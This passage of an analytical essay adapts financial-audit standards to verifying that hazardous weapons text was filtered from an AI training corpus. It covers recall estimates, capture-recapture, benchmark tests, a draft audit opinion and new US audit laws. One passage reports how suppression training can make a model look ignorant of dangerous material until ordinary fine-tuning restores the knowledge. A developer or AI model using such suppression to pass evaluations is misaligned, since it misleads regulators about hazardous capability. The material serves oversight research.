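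The IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Support Material Related to Technology* (2023), which covers similar questions, allows auditors to sample the flagged items if the sample can support a conclusion about all of them. It also calls for evidence about the unflagged items. Auditors who don't have time to investigate the results should change the audit plan rather than adjust the tool's settings just to reduce their workload. A corpus auditor faced with 10 million flags would be tempted to raise the cut-off, which would also hide some hazardous documents. The cut-off should therefore be chosen and justified before the scan.

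The IAASB also says that auditors still need performance materiality when they test every item, because the data may be incomplete or already "cleansed", or the tool may not address every risk. Singapore's accountancy institute, ISCA, adds in *Data Analytics in a Financial Statements Audit* (2021) that testing 100% of a population provides no more than reasonable assurance.

In August 2026 the IAASB proposed changes to three of its standards: ISA 330 on responding to risks, ISA 500 on audit evidence and ISA 520 on analytical procedures. The Australian standard-setter's summary, the AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), describes several that would matter to a corpus audit:

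| Standard | Proposed change | Effect on a corpus audit |
|---|---|---|
| ISA 330 | Auditors would no longer have to do substantive tests on every material item regardless of risk. They could rely on tests of controls alone if the risk isn't significant or near the top of the scale, and the controls reduce it enough | None in practice, because surviving hazardous text is a significant risk |
| ISA 500 | Auditors would have to evaluate the reliability of information, not just consider it. Relevant attributes include accuracy, completeness, authenticity and absence of bias | The auditor would have to check that the scanned files are complete and genuine |
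| ISA 520 | Auditors using an analytical procedure as a substantive test would need an expectation precise enough to detect a misstatement | A test of the trained model would have to be sensitive to a material amount of hazardous text |

In its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), the IAASB chose general principles over rules for particular technologies, so the new standards are unlikely to specify a minimum recall for a scanning tool. The consultation runs until 15 December 2026. The IAASB aims to finish the standards in the last quarter of 2027, and they would take effect at least 18 months after approval.

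Financial Express reports that India's audit regulator, the National Financial Reporting Authority, warned auditors who use AI tools to guard against "automation bias", the tendency to accept a machine's answer because it looks credible. The regulator also told firms not to rely on a vendor's accuracy claims without evaluating the tool themselves, and said that auditors remain responsible for their opinions however sophisticated the tool is. An AI agent that selects and tests audit samples needs closer scrutiny than a simple translation tool.

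This evaluation may be difficult. The IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) notes that some AI tools are "black-box" systems whose reasoning is hard to follow, and that vendors often withhold details to protect their intellectual property. According to Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026), the IAASB began publishing guidance on AI-enabled audit tools in November 2026, but the guidance adds no new requirements. A corpus auditor can measure a classifier's recall without understanding its reasoning, but needs hazardous documents like the ones the developer's filter missed, and those are hard to find.

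### Estimating what two scans missed

Auditors can use a second scan to estimate recall without such a collection. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If a fifth of the next catch has marks, they conclude that they marked about a fifth of the fish in the lake.

Suppose scan A finds 3,000 hazardous documents and scan B finds 2,500, with experts confirming each one. The two scans have 1,500 documents in common. Scan A therefore found 1,500 of scan B's 2,500 documents, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the hazardous documents in the corpus, the total is:

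N = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

= (3,000 × 2,500) / 1,500 = 5,000

| | Found by B | Missed by B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 1,500 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Missed by A | 1,000 | 1,000 (estimated) | 2,000 |
| Total | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |

Together the two scans found 4,000 different documents, so the estimate implies that another 1,000 were missed by both. The total matches the developer's claim of 5,000 surviving documents, and the statistical margin of error is only about 110 documents either way.

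That precision is misleading, because the calculation assumes that the scans make their mistakes independently. Two classifiers may both struggle with the same documents, particularly if their developers trained them on similar data. Here is what happens if half of 10,000 surviving documents are easy to recognise and half are hard:

| Type of document | Number in corpus | Chance that each scan finds one | Found by each scan | Found by both |
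|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5,000 | 80% | 4,000 | 3,200 |
| Hard | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 200 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 5,000 | 3,400 |

The formula gives 5,000 × 5,000 / 3,400, or about 7,400 documents, but the true number is 10,000. It implies that both scans missed about 750 documents, when they actually missed 3,400. The estimate is too low because both scans find the easy documents, so their results overlap heavily, and a larger overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many documents remain.

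The estimate is worse when both classifiers completely miss the same kind of document. Suppose the corpus also contained 20,000 hazardous documents in languages that neither classifier was trained on. The scans would still find 3,000 and 2,500 documents with 1,500 in common, so the estimate would still be 5,000. The true total would be 25,000, which is above the regulator's limit.

The auditor can reduce the problem by using scans that work differently, such as a classifier and a search based on the reference list. If each scan tends to find documents that the other misses, the overlap shrinks and the estimate comes out too high, which is the safer mistake. A third scan can help the auditor see which pairs of scans make similar mistakes, but it can't reveal documents that all three miss for the same reason. Documents that survived the developer's filter are likely to be hard for any classifier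 to detect, so the auditor should treat the estimate as a probable minimum.

A random sample is a useful check because people read the sampled documents whether or not software flagged them. Suppose the developer deletes the 4,000 documents the scans found, and experts then read a random 3.0 million of the rest. If the estimate is right and 1,000 hazardous documents remain, the sample will probably contain none of them. If the blind spot exists and 21,000 remain, the sample should contain about six, and the chance of finding none is 0.2%. This assumes that the readers understand the languages and recognise the hazardous documents.

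### Testing the trained model

The auditor can also test the trained model with questions about weapons. In audit terms, this is an analytical procedure, because it compares a result with what the auditor would expect if the developer's claim were true. If the filter left very little hazardous text, the model should do badly on these questions.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions about six areas of biology related to biological threats. They had trained otherwise identical models on filtered and unfiltered data, so they had good grounds for attributing the filtered models' lower scores to filtering. The developer of a very large model is unlikely to train a second copy on unfiltered data just for comparison, and without one the auditor doesn't know what score to expect.

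The benchmark tests only knowledge, as a proxy for whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Giving that help may also require interpreting images or using software tools. The benchmark also doesn't cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. If most of the surviving documents in the example corpus concerned one of those, the score might not change.

The format of the questions also affects scores. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by altering the models' internal calculations. This raised scores when the prompt listed all the possible answers, but not when the models had to rate each answer separately. The researchers suspected that the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions from the attack rather than any biology. The size of the test limits its precision. On one version with 868 four-option questions, a model that guessed every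 answer would usually score between 22% and 28%, so the test could easily miss a small gain in knowledge.

A low score is weak evidence of a clean corpus, even if the questions are good. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored at chance on one version of the test, although the filter probably missed about 2% of the hazardous documents. In the example corpus, that miss rate would leave enough hazardous documents to reach the regulator's limit.

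The problem is unavoidable because the regulator, for safety, set that limit at only a fifth of the roughly 100,000 documents at which researchers first detected a gain in knowledge. Unless the developer's model learns much more from each document than the researchers' models did, the corpus could hold several times the limit without raising the score. The proposed ISA 520 would also require auditors to investigate any difference larger than a threshold, which can't exceed performance materiality. Performance materiality here is 10,000 documents, about a tenth of the smallest number the test can detect.

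A developer can also lower the score without removing anything from the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues took models trained on unfiltered data and applied circuit breaking, a form of extra training that disrupts how a model processes harmful text. On the basic tests, these models showed about as little hazardous knowledge as the filtered ones. But the protection quickly broke down after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models' scores didn't change.

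An auditor could use the same comparison. The developer would provide the model as it was before any safety training, and the auditor would fine-tune a copy of the final model on harmless text. If the score rose sharply, the developer would have to explain where the knowledge came from. If the score stayed low, the auditor could be more confident that the model had no suppressed knowledge, but the corpus could still contain hazardous text that the model hadn't learned.

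Analytical procedures also can't replace tests of details for a significant risk. The PCAOB's research for its 2024 amendments found no example of an analytical procedure that would be enough by itself, and no commenter offered one. The auditor should therefore keep AP, the audit risk model's figure for these procedures, close to 1 after a low score.

A high score is more informative because it gives the auditor a reason to look for a dataset that skipped the filter, but it doesn't prove that one exists. The test questions may have been in the training data, or the model may have pieced the answers together from harmless documents. The example claim leaves the risk of piecing answers together to tests of the model. Under the PCAOB's amendments, an auditor who uses one procedure for two purposes has to achieve both. A test might be good enough to show the regulator that a model is dangerous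 but far too crude to show that fewer than 20,000 hazardous documents survived.

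## Weighing the findings and giving an opinion

The auditor has to reach one conclusion from several tests of the same corpus. Financial auditors do this under ISA 450, the international standard on evaluating misstatements. They list the errors they found, ask management to correct them, and decide whether those that remain are material, individually or together.

The guidance in ISA 450 distinguishes three kinds of misstatement. A factual misstatement is beyond doubt, such as a box the retailer counted twice. A judgemental misstatement is a disagreement with management, for instance over what damaged goods are worth. A projected misstatement is an estimate of the errors in a whole population, based on the errors found in a sample. In a corpus, the counterparts are a confirmed hazardous document, a dispute over borderline documents, and an estimate of how many hazardous documents survived.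 The developer can delete a confirmed document, but would have to find the ones that are only estimated to remain before deleting them.

### Adding up the errors

Suppose the filter missed two of 628 known hazardous documents in the recall test. The filter's estimated miss rate is 0.32%, so about 3,200 of the original 1 million hazardous documents survived. The auditor can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below 1%, which gives an upper limit of 10,000 surviving documents. The difference of 6,800 is the allowance for sampling risk. It is large because the estimate rests on only two misses, and another set of test documents might easily have produced none or five.

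The auditor adjusts the total for other findings. Suppose 500,000 scientific papers never went through the filter. Experts read 20,000 of them and find 100 hazardous ones, which projects to 2,500 across all 500,000. The auditor adds the 2,500 because the recall test covers only documents the filter processed. Suppose a scan of the corpus also found 1,200 hazardous documents that the filter had missed, and the developer deleted them. The estimate of 3,200 already included these documents, so the auditor subtracts 1,200.

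| Finding | Best estimate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents the filter missed | 3,200 | 10,000 |
| Hazardous papers that skipped the filter | 2,500 | 2,950 |
| Missed documents the developer has deleted | −1,200 | −1,200 |
| Total | 4,500 | 11,750 |

The auditor compares the upper limit of 11,750, not the best estimate, with the threshold of 20,000. The difference of 8,250 is a margin for problems that the calculation leaves out, such as test documents that were too easy to catch. If the developer runs the filter on the forgotten papers, the estimate falls to about 2,000 and the upper limit to about 8,800.

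The scan also checks the recall test. If it had found 12,000 missed documents, the upper limit of 10,000 would have been wrong, probably because the test documents were unlike those in the corpus.

The result also depends on how many hazardous documents the corpus held at the start. If there were 2 million, the same two misses give an estimate of 6,400 survivors and an upper limit of 20,000, which equals the threshold. That leaves no margin for anything else, so the auditor can't give a favourable opinion without more evidence. But the result doesn't show that the corpus is unacceptable, since the best estimate is less than a third of the threshold.

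The easiest evidence to gather is a sample of the documents the filter deleted. If the corpus started with 2 million hazardous documents and the filter's recall is as high as the test suggests, a sample of 1,000 should contain about 180 hazardous documents, twice as many as the developer's estimate implies. One person could read the sample in about 33 hours. If the sample supports the 2 million figure, the auditor needs a larger recall test. For example, if the filter missed nine of 3,000 new documents, the upper limit on hazardous documents left in the corpus would fall to about 10,500.

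### Finding one top-tier document

Suppose the auditor also finds one document in the most dangerous tier. Under the example's rules it is material by itself, so the auditor can't give a favourable opinion while it remains in the corpus. The developer can delete it in seconds, but whether that solves the problem depends on how the auditor found the document.

If one top-tier document turned up in a random sample of 3.0 million documents, the auditor would project about 3,300 in the whole corpus and could be 95% confident that there are at least 170. If the developer's claim were correct, there would be about 50, and a sample of this size would have had only a 1.5% chance of including any. The filter may work much worse on top-tier text than on the rest, or it may not have been applied to one of the sources, and deleting the one document would not fix either problem.

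A remaining document found by searching for known items is less alarming. Suppose the raw data contained 600 top-tier documents from the auditor's reference list, and the filter removed 599 of them. If the corpus originally held 10,000 top-tier documents, about 17 remain, with an upper limit of about 80. The true number may be higher, because documents on such lists are probably easier for the filter to catch.

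The overall count still matters after an auditor finds a top-tier document. The auditor needs it to judge whether the document was an isolated miss, and the regulator's limit of 20,000 applies either way.

The top-tier rule also gives developers a reason to prefer a careless auditor, because an auditor who searches less thoroughly finds fewer top-tier documents. The regulator should therefore approve the searches and the threshold in advance, and the auditor should report how likely the searches were to find a top-tier document if one was present.

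### Correcting the corpus or changing the opinion

The best response to a material finding is to fix the corpus before training. The developer deletes the documents, finds out why the earlier filtering missed them, and filters the affected sources again. It must also reissue its claim with a new hash and date. The auditor then repeats the tests that the change affects.

If the developer won't or can't do this, the auditor has to modify the opinion. Under ISA 705, the international standard on modified opinions, the choice depends on whether the auditor has found an error or lacks evidence, and on whether the problem is pervasive, meaning that it affects much more than one part of the accounts. Here is how the choices might apply to the corpus:

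| Opinion | When a financial auditor gives it | Possible finding in a corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | The problem is material but confined to one area | The auditor couldn't test one dataset of scanned documents |
| Adverse | The auditor has evidence of errors that are material and pervasive | Tests show that about 30,000 hazardous documents survive across many sources |
| Disclaimer | The auditor lacks the evidence for an opinion, and the possible errors are material and pervasive | The developer deleted the raw data and won't show its filter logs |

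A qualified opinion would be less useful for a corpus than for accounts. A bank told that accounts are sound "except for the inventory" can ignore the inventory figure and use the rest, but a regulator can't ignore the part of a model's learning that came from a doubtful dataset. The opinion helps only if the developer can still leave that dataset out of training.

A developer shouldn't benefit from refusing access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company withholds information without good reason, and cites ISA 705 as a precedent. But under ISA 705, a lack of evidence leads to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, not an adverse opinion. The regulator could get a stronger result by treating a disclaimer as a failed audit.

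The European Union's audits of large online platforms use different grades. According to EUR-Lex's *Digital Services Act*, a summary of the audit rules, the conclusion on each obligation is positive, positive with comments, or negative. "Positive with comments" means the platform complies but the auditor suggests improvements. This is milder than a qualified opinion, so a corpus auditor shouldn't use it for a dataset that nobody could test.

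### Why errors found after training are hard to correct

A company that finds a mistake in last year's accounts can publish corrected figures, but deleting a hazardous document after training corrects only the corpus. The model has already learned from the document, and that knowledge is spread across its parameters with everything else it learned, so the developer can't simply find and remove it.

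Further training can suppress hazardous knowledge, but this protection broke down easily in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. Selective gradient masking could make the knowledge easier to remove, but only if the developer used it during the original training.

The most dependable remedy is to train the model again without the documents. This may cost less if the documents were added only in mid-training, because the developer could go back to a copy saved before that stage and repeat only that part. In *Deep Ignorance*, mid-training made up only about 9% of the training. Removing a document from early pretraining would mean starting almost from scratch. If the developer has already released the model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies.

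The audit therefore has to finish before training starts. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite a figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases. One full-time reader works about 630 hours in that time, so reading a sample of 3.0 million documents would take about 160 people, or 480 if three experts read each document.

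### A draft opinion

The draft below assumes a smaller effort, in which readers spend about 10,000 hours screening 300,000 random documents and the auditor relies mainly on the recall test. The search for known documents found one top-tier document, and the developer has filtered the forgotten papers and reissued its claim. For simplicity, the draft leaves out the 1,200 documents from the scan.

> To the regulator: We examined the developer's filtered training corpus as it stood on 1 December 2026. The attached hash identifies the files. Using version 1 of the annex, we assessed whether more than 20,000 hazardous documents remain, a threshold you approved before we began. We tested the filter on 628 known hazardous documents, and it missed two. From a sample of deleted documents, we estimate that the filter removed no more than 1.2 million hazardous ones. These results suggest that about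 3,200 remain, with an upper limit of about 12,000. Our readers found no hazardous documents in a random sample of 300,000 from the filtered corpus. If they recognised every hazardous document, this sample had a 95% chance of including at least one if 100,000 remained, but only a 45% chance if 20,000 remained. A search for known documents found one in the most dangerous tier. The developer deleted it and filtered its source again, but others may remain. We give limited assurance. Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that more than 20,000 hazardous documents remain. We give no opinion on the developer's own figure of 5,000. Our conclusion depends on the test documents being typical of the hazardous text in the corpus. It does not cover models trained on other files or knowledge that a model could assemble from harmless documents, and it is not an opinion that any model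 is safe.

The auditor gives no opinion on the figure of 5,000 because the upper limit of 12,000 is far above it. The evidence is good enough to compare the corpus with the regulator's threshold but not to confirm the developer's claim.

### What assurance is attainable

The draft offers limited assurance because most of the evidence comes from 628 documents that may not be typical. Reasonable assurance about the count would require a random sample of millions of documents, or strong evidence that the test documents resemble the hazardous text in the corpus, and few audits are likely to have either.

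An auditor could more easily give reasonable assurance on the narrower claim that the developer ran a particular version of the filter, at a stated cut-off, on every document. The auditor can confirm this by re-running the filter, without anyone having to recognise hazardous text. The report could give reasonable assurance on this claim and limited assurance on the number of hazardous documents left in the data, as long as readers can't mistake one for the other.

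Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of whole AI companies. The levels differ in how much the auditor can see and how far the auditor has to trust the company. These are the main differences for a corpus audit, with the researchers' estimates from January 2026 of when each level would be feasible:

| Level | Access to training data | Typical length | Feasible |
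|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | The company's statements about its training | Weeks to a few months | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Subsets of the data | Months | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | The training data | Several years | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | The right to inspect the data, with tamper-evident logs | Continuous | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

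At AAL-1, a corpus auditor would have to take the developer's word for how it filtered the data. At AAL-2, the auditor could test the filter on the data provided, but couldn't scan the whole corpus or draw a random sample from it. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors at this level assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. The example audit needs roughly AAL-3 access, which includes records that could show which data the company trained on.

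The draft opinion gives only limited assurance, because one hazardous document in a million is hard to find even when the auditor can see every file. The AAL scale mainly addresses missing information and deception, which are more serious obstacles in most audits of AI companies. For a corpus, the auditor would have to report both the level of access and the statistical strength of the tests.

Cost is another limit. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. Reading a sample of 3.0 million documents from one corpus, with one reader per document, would cost $5 million at $50 an hour, a low rate for specialists.

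The opinion should stay valid for longer than most findings about AI. Gomez and colleagues expect assurance about a model's behaviour to go out of date quickly, partly because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. An opinion on a hashed corpus stays valid until the developer adds data or the experts revise their definition. An internal audit team that reports to the board, as Gomez and colleagues propose, could test each addition between outside audits.

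### What new rules ask of auditors

The latest American rules and pledges on AI audits mostly concern a company's safety procedures. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes four layers of checks in the accord. Each company monitors its models, including for biological and chemical threats, and an internal team checks the monitoring. An outside auditor assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee oversees the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no qualifications or methods for auditors, and doesn't require anyone to publish the auditors' reports.

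The companies have since agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports a White House statement of 3 December that the companies would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors could therefore start assessing internal controls a month before the companies settle the standards for them.

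Illinois has gone further with SB 315. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million will need an independent audit every year from 2028, and violations carry fines of up to $3 million. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the auditor must assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, evaluate its internal controls and identify material deviations. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit report, and give the report itself to state authorities.

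SB 315 also requires developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a developer promised in its framework to use a filter with 99.5% recall, the auditor would presumably have to check that promise. This might discourage developers from publishing such figures. The law also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but none seems to exist for counting hazardous documents.

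California regulates the auditors instead. Under AB 1405, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law must be on a state register from 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) lists what the auditor's report must contain, including the audit's scope, results and limitations, and remedies for any deficiencies. Auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) adds that they can't seek or accept a job with the company during the audit.

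Developers in California don't have to be audited, but under a companion law, SB 813, an audit is relevant, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm from a model. The governor asked for advice on stationing auditors inside AI companies. An auditor working there could record the hashes of training files as the developer used them, which would provide direct evidence that the developer trained the model on the audited corpus.

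### Criticisms of auditing itself

In his 1997 book *The Audit Society*, Michael Power called financial auditing a "ritual of verification". As Mökander summarises the argument, auditors do look at possible fraud, but their main function is to produce comfort. Mökander also describes how safety audits can become box-ticking exercises that create a false sense of security. A corpus audit could easily do the same. An auditor could interview engineers, inspect logs, read 10,000 documents and write a reassuring report, even though a sample that small could easily miss that the filter never ran.

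Mökander replies that regular, transparent procedures can still build trust between parties with competing interests. Those procedures work only if a bad corpus would probably fail the audit. The auditor should therefore report the chance that each test would have detected a material problem, as the draft opinion does for its random sample. A regulator could also test the auditor by secretly adding known hazardous documents to the copy under examination and checking whether the auditor finds them. Even with these measures, the auditor must judge whether the test documents are typical, so part of the assurance will always rest on trust.

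Another criticism is that the company under examination usually chooses and pays its auditor, as European platforms already do. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025) warns that auditors may want to protect their business with platforms whose accounts they also audit. It quotes Terzis and colleagues, who argue that platforms may choose auditors with easy benchmarks. A corpus auditor could please a client by, for example, reading the definition narrowly or collecting test documents that are easy to catch.

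Milad Pira, an academic quoted in KERO's *California creates independent AI auditors*, replies that independence is about whether the auditor can tell the truth without consequences, not "about who writes the check". That test is reasonable, but an auditor who depends on a client for next year's fee may not pass it. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, standardising contracts and requiring a waiting period before staff move between auditors and developers. They think someone other than the company should pay for audits from AAL-3 upwards.

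For a corpus audit, the regulator could choose the auditor and pay the fee from a levy on developers. Illinois already charges large developers to help fund the administration of SB 315, so a levy for audits would extend an existing idea. The regulator would also have to approve the definition and the sources of the test documents, because an auditor free to choose them could still favour a developer that paid indirectly.

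The public may also read "not material" as "safe". Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what an audit means and what people think it means. A favourable opinion on a corpus doesn't make the model harmless, just as a favourable opinion on a company's accounts doesn't make its shares a good investment. Even if the corpus were clean, a user could give the model hazardous text directly.

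Careful wording helps, which is why the draft opinion gives numbers and never uses the phrase "not material". But few people will read the opinion, and a developer could advertise its training data as "independently audited" without mentioning the 12,000 hazardous documents that might remain. The regulator could make the developer publish the upper limit and the assurance level wherever it mentions the audit. The regulator also should not treat a favourable opinion as enough to justify release, since the auditor examined the corpus, not the model.
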